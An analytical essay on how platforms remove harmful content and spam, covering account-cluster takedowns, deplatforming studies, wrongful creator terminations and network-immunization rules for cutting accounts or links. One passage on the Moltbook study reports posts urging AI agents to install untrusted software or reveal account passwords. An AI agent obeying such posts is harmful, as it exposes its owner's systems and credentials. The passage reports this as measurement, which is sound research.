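It is hard to say how often platforms misapply their own rules when they remove content. The figures that look most alarming come from a report by the Future of Free Speech project, which collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023 and checked which of them later disappeared. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the missing comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. But some commenters had probably deleted their own comments, page owners can delete comments too, and platforms ban plenty of legal material, such as spam,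 so we can learn little from these figures about how often platforms make mistakes.

When harmful items are rare, automatic removal can delete mostly harmless ones. Suppose that a platform receives 10 million uploads a day and that one in a thousand is harmful, which is close to the share of illegal comments that Truong and colleagues derived for YouTube in Germany. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the platform deletes everything that the classifier flags, it correctly removes 9,500 items a day and wrongly removes 99,900, so more than nine in ten removals are mistakes. Human review would catch most of these mistakes, and about 160 reviewers could do it if each made 700 decisions a day. But harmful items can spread while they wait for review. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms delete only the obvious cases at once, and reduce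 the visibility of doubtful ones until a reviewer has decided.

Appeals correct some wrongful removals. In November 2024 the Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of three Facebook posts that showed a violent news event in Russia. But delay limits the value of these corrections, as it does for removals. Facebook posts get most of their engagement in the first day or two, so a post restored after a week has lost most of its potential audience. For news, restoring a post that late does little to undo the removal.

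## Removing whole groups of linked accounts

Someone whose video is taken down can cheaply generate another, so a platform may remove that person's accounts instead. Accounts are harder to replace, because a new one starts without followers and, on YouTube, without a share of advertising income. Suppose a spammer puts $20 worth of effort into setting up each account and posts ten videos a day from it. If the account lasts 100 days, the set-up cost is 2 cents per video. If the platform removes it after two days, the cost is $1 per video, and a video that earns 10 cents in advertising no longer covers that cost.

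Removing linked accounts one at a time works poorly. Someone with ten accounts who loses one still has nine, which can repost its videos and direct its followers to a replacement. In *Disrupting hate*, a study of Facebook's removals of hate organizations, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) argue that removing the leaders all at once makes it harder for them to regroup, because no accounts remain to help returning members find one another.

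Removing a whole group of linked accounts is a form of takedown that falls between deleting items and cutting links. Some mathematical models treat it as a separate strategy. Banning an account removes all its links, so banning an entire cluster closes every path that runs through it. The platform also doesn't have to recognise every variant of the content. Even if half of a spammer's videos escape matching, they disappear with the accounts that posted them.

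But removing producers mainly reduces the number of seeds, and does little to lower R if ordinary users are passing the content on. On the even network described earlier, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of ten independent variants with an R of 1.1 takes off. If the platform removes the accounts behind eight of them before they spread, the chance falls to 32%. At an R of 3, the chance that at least one of the remaining two takes off is still more than 99%.

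### How platforms tie accounts together

Accounts count as linked here when there are signs that the same person or organization runs them. Google's engineers call a group of linked accounts a cluster, even if its members never follow or mention one another.

Platforms have evidence that outsiders lack, such as the devices and internet connections people use to log in. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes Google software that investigates suspicious groups of channels. One part looks for shared devices and networks, and for synchronized bursts of uploads. The paper's example of strong evidence is a group whose channels all have the same operating system version and upload within the same five seconds. Another part looks for scripts written to the same template.

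Outside researchers must rely on what accounts do in public, which is easier to misread. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) grouped TikTok accounts that used similar sequences of hashtags around an election. Some groups looked automated, with names made of "user" and digits. But the method also picked out political parties' own campaign accounts, which are entitled to coordinate, and possibly people who used a party's hashtag to criticise it.

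Busy accounts and popular items also produce accidental matches. Sharing the same ten obscure videos is stronger evidence that two accounts are linked than sharing the day's most popular video. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, therefore compare the similarity of two accounts with what chance would produce, given how active the accounts are and how popular the items are. They then multiply the resulting probabilities across different kinds of evidence and across an account's possible partners. On nine sets of known information operations, with more than 152,000 accounts in all, combining the evidence this way improved detection, although the results varied between operations.

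Linking accounts requires several kinds of evidence because the number of possible pairs is so large. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of matching closely on shared links and, independently, a 1 in 100 chance of matching closely on posting times. Only 1 unrelated pair in 10,000 would match on both by accident. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so about 500,000 unrelated pairs would match on both.

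Some evidence suggests that public behaviour is often enough to identify coordinated accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts active in Japanese-language X, identified 734,173 accounts as coordinated. X had suspended 96.79% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of 57,200 other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so the overlap does not prove that either the researchers or X classified the accounts correctly, but they were probably detecting the same thing.

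### Google's detector for video channels

The most detailed public description of removing groups of AI spam accounts comes from Google. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that combines a detector of related accounts with a classifier of synthetic content. The paper does not name the platform, but it is presumably YouTube, which Google owns.

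The detector uses Google's private data on infrastructure and activity timing to find channels that probably have the same controller or run on the same script. The classifier first uses a model to condense a channel's video frames, sound, transcripts, titles and upload pace into a short text summary. A large language model then uses the summary to classify whether the channel mass-produces synthetic content. The engineers adapt this second model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so they can update it quickly when a new video generator appears.

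The system targets a group of channels if the detector links them with high confidence and enough of them show similar synthetic patterns. It acts automatically on clear violations, drops clear non-violations, and sends the rest to human reviewers. It collects evidence over a fixed period before it decides, so a new channel's first videos may well reach their audience.

For automatic enforcement, Google set the classifier's thresholds so that 92 to 95% of its positive decisions were correct. At that setting, it caught 83% of stories read by a synthetic voice and 68% of generated sexual material. If each positive decision closed a channel, at least one closure in twenty would be a mistake, which is a lot, and Mathur and colleagues present the requirement for a group as a safeguard. Suppose that a classifier catches 68% of spam channels and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and that the platform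 removes a group of three related channels only if the classifier flags at least two. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the platform removes 76% of the spam groups and only about 0.03% of the innocent ones, both better than judging each channel alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a classifier that misclassifies someone's narrated history videos on one channel will probably misclassify them on a second.

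It is less clear how much Google has used the system. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), in an abstract of *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, call it a deployed system and report that it led to the termination of 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels in six months, or about 5,000 channels a week. A later abstract by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) and the full text both omit this count. The later abstract instead reports an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week, covering six types of synthetic abuse, with a false-positive rate below 0.05%. The estimate of reviewers' time saved also changed, from about 83 hours over an unstated period to more than 1,100 hours a week. None of these versions explains the changes, so the figure of 130,000 is best treated as provisional.

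A false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean at most about 8 innocent channels a week, or roughly 200 in six months. The full text also reports that less than 1% of decisions were overturned. If that applied to 130,000 terminations, there could be up to 1,300 reversals. Reversals don't include mistakes that nobody contested.

Clusters in the first abstract averaged 2.6 channels. If every cluster had at least two, at least 70% had two or three. Either most of the operators were small, or the detector found only some of their channels. Small groups also make spammers harder to identify, because a person with two or three channels is as likely to be an ordinary creator with a side project as a spammer. None of the versions reports how many views the removals prevented or how many operators came back.

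### What a large network looks like

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes a group of channels ten times the size of Google's average. DFRLab, which researches disinformation, found 26 channels that posted political news in English and Russian, much of it about the war in Ukraine. The channels mixed real events with invented ones, such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated presenters behind a news desk. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits.

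All the evidence of coordination was public. Two channels used identical thumbnails, and some videos on one still carried the other's branding. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. Several moved in parallel from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine. Any one of these signs could be due to coincidence or copying, but together they make common control likely.

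The 26 channels had just under 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views in total. One channel had over a billion of those views, while the smallest had 13 subscribers. These are lifetime totals, and some of the channels were created years before the network became active in 2025, the oldest in 2007, so part of the audience may predate the AI videos. The concentration still matters for enforcement, because a platform that found every channel except the largest would have missed more than half of the views.

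Some channels became unavailable during the investigation, but new ones with the same signs of AI production appeared. On March 23, 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still active. Removing a few channels from such a network does little if the operator can add new ones at the same rate.

YouTube has removed other groups of this kind. In January 2026 it terminated 16 channels with 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). In September it acted against "ghost creators", a network that used AI to make cheap political videos for advertising money. Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, reported that the action targeted accounts that their outlet, Semafor, had named earlier that week. Emarat Al Youm's *«يوتيوب» تشن حملة ضد «صنّاع المحتوى الوهميين» وتغلق 20 قناة* (2026) put the number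 of closed channels at 20. The 4.7 billion views came before the removals, and nobody has published how many later views the removals prevented.

### What bulk removal did on Twitter

The best field evidence comes from removals unrelated to AI. On January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's. To study the effects, Stefan McCabe and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) followed about 550,000 US users matched to voter registration records, which excluded most bots, and counted tweets that linked to websites known for misinformation.

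*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the daily share of misinformation tweets fell sharply straight after the removals. Some of the decrease came from people who kept their accounts. Users who had followed the removed accounts posted less misinformation afterwards, and some of the heaviest posters left Twitter voluntarily. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a release from the University of California, Riverside, adds that the panel's roughly 600 "super sharers", the top 0.1% by misinformation shared, fell in number by more than half. The number of people sharing QAnon conspiracy material dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

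McCabe and colleagues could not reliably say how much of this decline the removals caused. The attack, the news coverage of it and the end of the election dispute all came within the same few weeks, and any of them could have made people post less about a stolen election. The study covered only Twitter, so it could not count what people posted after moving to other platforms.

Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in a longer study, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They analysed more than 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from 2020 to 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 clusters by who retweeted whom. After the January removals, the odds that a tweet came from the cluster that had included Trump's account fell to about a seventh of what earlier trends predicted. But from March 2021,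 when Twitter also began to suspend accounts that repeatedly posted medical misinformation, two neighbouring right-wing clusters produced a much larger share of the tweets than predicted. Their retweets per follower were 12% and 88% above the forecast, and they linked to less reliable websites than before.

Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that removing accounts seems to have been counterproductive, though they avoid claiming that it caused the increase. The vaccine rollout began at almost the same time as the removals and could have made these clusters more active by itself. The study also covers only vaccines. At the least, it shows that a large one-off removal did not keep neighbouring clusters from growing over the next two years. By contrast, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, found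 that the news surveyed users shared became more politically extreme straight after the removals and then moved back towards the centre. Results here therefore depend heavily on how long researchers track users.

### What it did on Facebook

Thomas and Wahedi ran a cleaner test, using six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. The dates depended on when Facebook's investigators had collected enough evidence, so they had little to do with what the audience was doing. The researchers could therefore compare people whose organization Facebook had just removed with people, over the same days, whose organization it had not yet removed. They counted someone as part of the audience if, in the previous month, that person had seen more than four items from the removed members or interacted with them directly. They followed their main sample of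 26,359 people daily for 44 days.

People in the audience saw nearly half a hateful item less per day, a drop of roughly 10% from an average of 4.9. The drop remained when the researchers excluded everything that the removed members had posted. People in the audience also interacted less with one another. The quarter who had seen the most of the organization's content initially viewed and posted more hateful material. In a longer, 73-day dataset, this backlash disappeared and they too fell below their expected level.

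Both researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and outsiders cannot check the individual data. The researchers used a Facebook classifier to determine which items counted as hateful. They could not see what people did on other platforms or compare removal with milder measures such as labels. They expect their results to hold better on sites where users form communities than on sites where software recommends individual items.

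This last limit is important for AI spam. A hate organization's audience lost people they knew and a place to meet. Someone who watches an AI news channel may have no idea who runs it, and when the channel disappears, the feed will show them another video, perhaps from a similar producer. Removing a group of spam channels prevents their future posts, but there is no good reason yet to expect the additional decrease among the remaining audience that the Twitter and Facebook studies found.

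### Legitimate creators caught in the removals

Wrongly linking two accounts can do more harm than wrongly deleting a post, because the owner can lose years of work and a source of income. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, someone whose channel is terminated may not use, own or create any other channel. The rule also covers channels in which that person appears repeatedly or prominently.

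In November 2025, YouTube terminated a channel belonging to Enderman, a technology creator with over 350,000 subscribers, because its systems had linked the channel to a Japanese one with copyright strikes. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Enderman denied any connection and later got the channel back. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that Scrachit Gaming, a creator with 402,000 subscribers, also lost a channel over an alleged link to the same Japanese channel. YouTube restored it the day the creator complained on X. It is unclear whether a person had reviewed the link before either termination. Both creators had large followings that could draw attention to their complaints, and a creator with 500 subscribers might have waited much longer.

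Constantin describes a broader complaint from "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but never appear on camera. They say YouTube's campaign against AI slop penalizes them too, though much of their complaint concerns recommendations rather than terminations. Their worry about terminations is reasonable, because a faceless creator may use a synthetic voice, follow the same template each week and run three channels from one computer, all of which are signals that Google's system checks for. Such a creator differs from a spammer in the work that goes into the videos, which is much harder for software to measure.

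Creators have one year to appeal, and YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination, according to PPC Land. Several creators said they were rejected within minutes and doubted that anyone had read their appeals. In response, YouTube reviewed hundreds of complaints on social media and said on November 13, 2025 that it had upheld the vast majority of the terminations and reversed only a handful. It also said that both software and people decide which channels are related. The review is weak evidence about the overall error rate because YouTube was checking its own decisions, and only those that creators had complained about publicly.

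Under a pilot that began in October 2025, some creators who lose an appeal can request a new YouTube channel one year after termination, but YouTube excludes those it removed for copyright infringement. Search Engine Journal notes that the new channel starts without the old videos or subscribers.

YouTube is also testing a gentler procedure for some channels that face termination for spam. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, reported in October that owners get 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos, or to delete every video on the channel. Owners who wipe the channel can keep its subscribers, name and monetization status. For a human creator wrongly suspected of spam, this is far better than losing the channel, although deleting years of real work is still a serious loss. Spammers lose little, because AI can refill an empty channel within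 days and they keep the subscribers, who took the longest to collect.

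## Choosing which accounts or links to cut

Removing a spammer's accounts does little to stop ordinary users from passing the content on, and a platform cannot restrict all of them. To bring R below 1, it has to find the few accounts or links that carry most of the spread. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they have 1,000 doses of a vaccine for 100,000 people, and they use "immunization" to mean choosing whom to protect so that an outbreak dies out. On a platform, immunizing an account means stopping content from passing through it. The platform can do this by suspending the account or, more mildly, by turning off its ability to reshare while still letting its owner read and write to friends. Most of the research concerns diseases, and nearly all of it consists of simulations.

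### Random accounts, their neighbours and the largest accounts

The rules for choosing accounts differ mainly in how much the platform needs to know to apply them. The uneven network described earlier, in which 99 of every 100 accounts have 7 links and the other has 307, shows how much this knowledge helps. At T = 0.05, content on this network has an R of almost 5.

| Rule | Procedure | What the platform must know | Accounts to disable before R falls below 1 |
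|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Pick accounts at random and disable them | Only a list of accounts | 80% |
| Neighbours of random accounts | Pick an account at random, follow one of its links at random, and disable the account at the other end | The links of the accounts it picks | 5% |
| Neighbours picked twice | Do the same, but disable an account only when it comes up a second time | The same | 1% |
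| Largest first | Rank all accounts by number of links and disable them from the top | The number of links of every account | 0.8% |

The second rule works so well because large accounts are only 1% of accounts, but a random link leads to one of them 30.7% of the time. If the platform makes about 6 picks for every 100 accounts, it catches roughly 83% of the large accounts, which is enough to bring R below 1. It also disables about 4% of the small accounts, with almost no benefit. Disabling an account only after its second pick spares nearly all of the small accounts but requires about 10 picks per 100 accounts.

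Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed the neighbour rule, under the name acquaintance immunization, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. It relies on the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. They considered the worst case, in which content passes along every link it can, on networks where the number of accounts with k links falls off as a power of k. Stopping the spread then requires disabling practically every account if accounts are chosen at random, but about a quarter of them under the neighbour rule.

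Small changes improve the rule further. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) recommends asking the randomly chosen person for a friend who is better connected, which worked almost as well as choosing the best-connected people first on three real social networks. For networks whose links differ in strength, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes a version in which it is better to choose neighbours connected by strong links. A platform could do this by picking the contact whose posts an account reshares most often.

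Another method is to look at a handful of accounts at a time and disable the one with the most connections. Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, tested this on simulated networks of a million nodes. On networks with randomly placed links, samples of about ten nodes worked nearly as well as ranking the whole network. Networks where links are very unevenly distributed need larger samples, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size.

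These shortcuts can be useful even to a company like Meta, which can count every account's followers. What matters is how much content passes through an account, and a follower count only approximates that. A celebrity with 10 million followers who never reshares anything is a poor target. A scam video may also spread through private messages or another company's app, where the platform sees only some of the links and a rule that works from partial data is useful.

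Cutting the accounts with the most links first helps a platform more when links are spread unevenly across the network. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an infection that people can catch repeatedly. When everyone had a similar number of links, immunizing the most-linked people first worked no better than choosing at random. On a very uneven network, random immunization stopped the infection only when it covered nearly everyone, while starting with the most-linked people stopped it at about 16%. On a real map of 6,313 parts of the internet, which is also very uneven, immunizing a quarter of the parts at random cut the infection's prevalence by less than half, whereas starting with the most-linked parts eliminated it after very few were immunized.

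### Accounts that lie between clusters

The largest accounts are often in the middle of a cluster, where most of their links lead to people who would have seen the content anyway. An account with 12 links, three of them to other clusters, may do more to spread a video across the platform. The usual measure of this is betweenness, the number of shortest paths between pairs of other accounts that run through a given account. The platform disables the account with the highest betweenness, recomputes, and repeats.

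Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated outbreaks among 2,000 people in 50 clusters. As the clusters became more separate, a person's number of links became a poorer guide to their betweenness, so vaccinating the people with the most links first missed many of the bridges between clusters. With few doses of vaccine, choosing by betweenness led to smaller outbreaks. A related measure, which counts all paths instead of only the shortest but gives long ones less weight, did better still and was the best rule overall on five networks built from Facebook friendships at American universities. These networks were meant to approximate who might catch flu from whom, not what people shared on Facebook, so the researchers kept only friends who lived in the same dormitory or took the same subject in the same year.

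Both measures need a complete map. Salathé and Jones therefore also devised a "community bridge finder", which needs only the links of the accounts it visits:

1. Start at a random account and walk from link to link, never returning to an account.
2. At each new account, check whether it links to anyone visited earlier, apart from the account just left. If it does, the walk is probably still in the same cluster and continues.
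3. If it does not, pick two of its other neighbours at random and check whether either links back to the accounts already visited. If one does, continue the walk.
4. If neither does, the walk has probably entered a new cluster. Disable the last account before the crossing and start again somewhere else.

This mostly matched or beat the neighbour rule, especially on the Oklahoma network, which had the most distinct clusters. It did worse when the clusters were almost completely separate, because outbreaks then rarely left the cluster where they began and there was little point in disabling the accounts that linked clusters. Gong, Tang and colleagues (2013), in *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks*, extended the idea to look for "bridge hubs", accounts with many links to other clusters. According to Ghalmane, El Hassouni and Cherifi (2018), in *Immunization of networks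 with non-overlapping community structure*, this version disables each bridge hub together with one of its contacts in another cluster, and compares well with the original.

A platform that has a map, but one too large for computing betweenness, can use a method from Masuda (2009), in *Immunization of networks with community structure*. It treats each cluster as a single node:

1. Divide the network into clusters with any fast clustering program.
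2. Draw a second network whose nodes are the clusters, and weight each connection by the number of links between the two clusters.
3. Score each cluster by how well it connects to other clusters that themselves score highly.
4. Score each account by multiplying (roughly) the score of its own cluster by the total score of the clusters that its outside links lead to.
5. Disable the account with the highest score, update the scores and repeat. Once no two clusters are connected, disable the accounts with the most links inside their own cluster.

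Masuda tested this on four real networks of 10,000 to 100,000 nodes. With a suitable clustering program, the method broke up three of them (physics citations, web pages and users of an encryption program) after fewer removals than largest first did. It had no clear advantage on the fourth, a university's email network, perhaps because that network has no strong clusters. Recomputing betweenness after every removal worked better on small simulated networks, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Going from 5,000 accounts to 50 million would multiply the time by a trillion.

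Kobayashi and Masuda (2016) developed this approach in *Fragmenting networks by targeting collective influencers at a mesoscopic level* and compared it with a strong alternative that ranks accounts by their own links and those of accounts a few steps away. On 12 real networks, the cluster-based version, using the clustering program Infomap, needed 15 to 50% fewer removals to shrink the largest connected part below 5% of the network. With four of the other five clustering programs they tried, it was reliably better only where clusters were strong.

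The best way to rank accounts for removal depends on how distinct the network's clusters are. Ghalmane and colleagues tested three rankings that gave different weight to an account's links inside its cluster, its links outside, and the number of other clusters it reaches. Accounts that bridge clusters matter most when the clusters are distinct, but targeting large accounts works better when the clusters blur into one another.

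Gupta, Singh and Cherifi (2014), in *Community-based Immunization Strategies for Epidemic Control*, offer a less demanding compromise. Within each cluster, they disabled either the accounts with the most links to other clusters or those with the most links inside. Both rules did almost as well as ranking the whole network by size or betweenness, and better than the bridge finder. The table compares their results with some of the others, including those from *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data* (Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which simulated diseases on artificial networks that resemble a real one of drug users and their contacts.

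| Test | Simulated network | Rule | Accounts disabled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani | Even | Random or largest first | 38.5% | Spread stops |
| Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani | Very uneven | Largest first | 16% | Spread stops |
| Cohen and colleagues | Very uneven | Neighbours of random accounts | About 25% | Spread stops |
| Gupta and colleagues | 7,500 nodes in clusters | Largest first or highest betweenness | 30% | Spread stops |
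| Gupta and colleagues | 7,500 nodes in clusters | Community bridge finder | 50% | Spread stops |
| Rosenblatt and colleagues | 1,000 nodes | Largest first | 5% | Average outbreak falls from 58% of nodes to 17% |
| Rosenblatt and colleagues | 1,000 nodes | Largest first | 10% | Average outbreak falls to 4% |

The rows differ in how contagious the infection is, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Still, no platform is going to disable 16 or 30% of its users, even if it only switches off resharing. When Gupta and colleagues raised the transmission rate ninefold, the 30% figure rose to 50%. For very contagious content, then, the realistic aim is to make outbreaks smaller, as in the sixth row, where disabling a well-chosen 5% cut the average outbreak by more than two thirds without bringing R below 1.

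Even 5% would be harsh, because most of these people have done nothing wrong. The largest accounts belong to newspapers, politicians and entertainers. A platform could more easily defend restricting only suspect items, such as by holding a large account's reshare of an unverified video until somebody has looked at it.

### Cutting links instead of accounts

Disabling an account that forms a bridge between two clusters cuts more links than necessary. If the account has 50 links inside its cluster and one outside, disabling it cuts all 51. Cutting only the outside link reduces spread between the clusters just as much and leaves the person's other links in place. To cut a link, the platform might stop showing one account's posts in another's feed, or block forwarding from one group to another.

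Betweenness also works for links. The platform finds the shortest paths between all pairs of accounts, cuts the link that the most paths cross, recomputes the paths and repeats. All traffic between two clusters must use the few links that join them, so the procedure cuts those links first and the network splits into its clusters. Masuda notes that this procedure is also a way of finding clusters, and that it has the same cubic running time. On a large platform, it is more practical to run a fast clustering program and treat every link between two clusters as a candidate for cutting.

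*Bridges in social networks*, a review, describes similar work on rumours. In one set of simulations, rumours that started at bridge hubs spread faster and further than those that started elsewhere. In another, a method that blocked the bridges between communities first suppressed rumours better.

### How many bridges have to go

To estimate how many links between clusters a platform must cut, suppose that links join clusters at random, that content spreads through any cluster it reaches, and that each cluster has an average of c links that carry the content to other clusters. The clusters then behave like the accounts on the even network described earlier, with c in place of R. The share S of clusters in the giant component solves S = 1 − e^(−cS).

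| Links per cluster that carry content (c) | Share of links cut, starting from c = 4 | Clusters in the giant component | Average share of clusters reached from one random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 58% | 34% |
| 1.1 | 73% | 18% | 3% |
| 1 | 75% | none | close to 0 |

Cutting half of the links does little to contain the content, which can still reach four in five clusters because other paths usually remain. Wide spread stops only once three quarters of the links are cut, and most of the benefit comes as the cuts approach that level. Raising the share of links cut from 63% to 73% shrinks the giant component (the largest connected part of the network) by 40 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from cutting the first 50%.

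The last column is a little more encouraging because it accounts for seeds that start in a cluster outside the giant component and so never travel far. By this measure, cutting half of the links reduces the average spread of a single seed by about a third. But someone who posts ten variants in ten clusters is almost certain to reach the giant component with at least one, so the third column is the better guide for bulk posting.

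Content can still spread between clusters after a platform crosses the threshold. Content that starts in one cluster reaches an average of five clusters at c = 0.8 and two at c = 0.5, counting the one where it started. The platform also has to keep cutting because users make new links.

The calculation assumes that the platform cuts links between clusters at random. If a few clusters have far more outside links than the rest, the platform can get below the threshold with fewer cuts by cutting their links first, for the same reason that removing the largest accounts first works better than removing accounts at random. However, c counts only the links that carry the content, and a more contagious item spreads over more links. Cuts that contain an ordinary rumour may therefore fail to contain a sensational one on the same network.

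### Lowering the largest eigenvalue

Other methods ignore clusters and cut links to reduce the network's largest eigenvalue, λ. One way to compute λ is to give every account a score of 1, then repeatedly replace each account's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. After many rounds the scores grow by almost the same factor each time, and that factor is λ. If everyone has 10 links, λ is 10. Content can spread widely when T × λ is above 1, so lowering λ raises the threshold for T. At λ = 10 the threshold is T = 0.1, as on the even network.

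The final scores can be used to choose which accounts or links to cut. Masuda describes earlier work by Restrepo and colleagues, who calculated that removing an account lowers λ by a fraction of about u²/Σu², where u is the account's final score and Σu² is the sum of all the squared scores. By the same approximation, cutting the link between accounts i and j lowers λ by about 2uᵢuⱼ/Σu². The procedure is to cut the link with the highest product of scores, recompute the scores and repeat. This is much quicker than counting shortest paths, and it suits networks without strong clusters.

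This method can work very badly on a clustered network, because λ does not distinguish content that fills one cluster from content that crosses the whole platform. Masuda makes this point about accounts, and it applies equally to links. Take 100 clusters of 50 accounts, where each account is linked to everyone in its cluster and has two links outside it. Every account then has 51 links and the same score, so the method does not favor bridges over other links. At T = 0.05, it must cut about 77,000 of the network's 127,500 links to bring λ down from 51 to 20.

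Only 5,000 of those links run between clusters. Each cluster has 100 of them, and at T = 0.05 about four carry the content from one cluster to the next, so c is 4 and cutting three quarters of them is enough. That means cutting 3,750 links instead of 77,000, but the content still reaches about 44 of the 50 accounts in any cluster where it takes off. Cutting only these links may be acceptable for a false story about an election, but it would be useless against a sexual image of a student circulating in a cluster of the student's classmates.

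### What happened when Reddit isolated two communities

Platforms do not publish experiments in which they cut links between clusters, but Reddit has done something similar by "quarantining" some communities (subreddits) instead of banning them. Members of a quarantined subreddit can still post, but it disappears from Reddit's search results and recommendations, and anyone who goes there directly has to click through a warning. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, a forum known for misogyny, in 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, in 2019.

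*Quarantined!* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2022) used more than 85 million posts to study Reddit's quarantines of r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald. The number of newcomers fell by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and by 58% at r/The_Donald, but existing members used as much misogynistic and racist language as before.

One would expect this from the network model. A quarantine closes paths into a community but leaves the links among its members alone, so it limits recruitment without affecting what members say to each other. Cutting the links between clusters by the same two percentages, starting from c = 4, would leave c = 0.8 in one case and 1.7 in the other, on opposite sides of the threshold. The comparison is loose, because the study counted people coming in, and members of a quarantined community can still carry its ideas to other parts of Reddit. Both forums were also long established,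 with a large core of committed members. A quarantine might have more effect on a young community that still depends on newcomers.

### Whether harmful material sits in clusters

The two subreddits were easy to isolate because they had names, boundaries and an established character. Bridge cutting works best when harmful material is concentrated in communities like these. Some harmful material is, such as that of the hate organizations Facebook removed, which had core members and a recognisable audience. But a scam or AI spam account can operate anywhere in the network, and its operator has good reason to avoid isolated communities because the victims are elsewhere.

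10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) found harmful posts mixed into ordinary discussions on Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where AI agents (programs that act on their owners' behalf) post and reply to one another. The researchers collected 228,684 posts from January 28 to February 13, 2026, and a language model classed 18.28% of them as harmful. These posts appeared in the busiest discussions, including those about trading and tools for automating work, rather than in separate areas. Some urged other agents to install untrusted software or reveal their account passwords.

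The 18% figure is probably too high. About 70% of the harmful posts were classed as manipulative rhetoric, the category where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Only 1.48% of all posts were plainly malicious, and a security expert checked those. The researchers also grouped posts by topic, not by who followed or answered whom, so they showed that harmful posts share subjects with harmless ones, but the accounts behind them could still form their own cluster. People can also post on Moltbook through agents' accounts, so it is a poor guide to how agents behave on their own.

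Isolating a community with Moltbook's mixture of posts would cut off more than four harmless posts for each harmful one, and the harmful posts would still reach the people they were aimed at. Removing the accounts that produced the most harmful posts was the better option in this case. Two accounts, probably with the same operator, produced 7,179 of the posts in two campaigns on a single day, nearly 5,000 of them within one minute. If the model classed all of these as harmful, removing the two accounts would have eliminated about a sixth of the harmful posts on the site.

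Bridge cutting should therefore work better against extremist movements and conspiracy theories, whose followers seek each other out, than against fraud and spam, which target strangers. A platform can check this before it cuts anything by taking a sample of known harmful items, finding which clusters they have appeared in, and comparing their spread across clusters with that of ordinary items. If 80% of the harmful items appear in 5% of clusters, isolating those clusters is worth trying.

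### Working from an incomplete or mistaken map

All of these rules perform worse when the map of the network is wrong. To measure how much worse, Rosenblatt and colleagues hid a random part of each network, used each rule to choose whom to immunize from what remained, and then ran the outbreak on the full network. Hidden people could still spread the disease, but most versions of the rules could not select them for immunization.

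With 5% of people immunized by largest first, the average outbreak grew from 17% of the network when nobody was hidden to 26% when 80% were. With 10% immunized, it grew from 4% to 24%. Doubling the number of people immunized therefore cut the outbreak by three quarters when nobody was hidden, but made almost no difference when 80% were. A platform that can see only a fifth of the accounts involved would do better to find more of them before it restricts more of those it knows.

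Largest first and betweenness remained the best rules until 40 to 80% of the network was missing, depending on the network and the number immunized. Beyond that, neighbour rules did better. One version, which added each newly named neighbour to the list of people to ask, did about as well with most of the network hidden as with a complete list. Every rule beat random choice at every level of missing data. The advantage was smaller on networks that resembled school friendships, where nobody has a very large number of links.

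These tests hid people at random, which makes them easier than real conditions. The accounts missing from a platform's map are likely to be the ones that matter, such as members of private groups or spammers who avoid visible links to one another.

Errors in finding clusters are harder to notice, because a clustering program always returns an answer. *On community structure in complex networks* (Cherifi, Palla and colleagues, 2019) explains that one of the most common methods tends to merge small, tight clusters into large ones and to split large, loose ones into pieces. If the program merges two clusters, the bridges between them look like internal links, so the platform never considers cutting them. If it splits a cluster, the platform cuts ordinary friendships and gains little.

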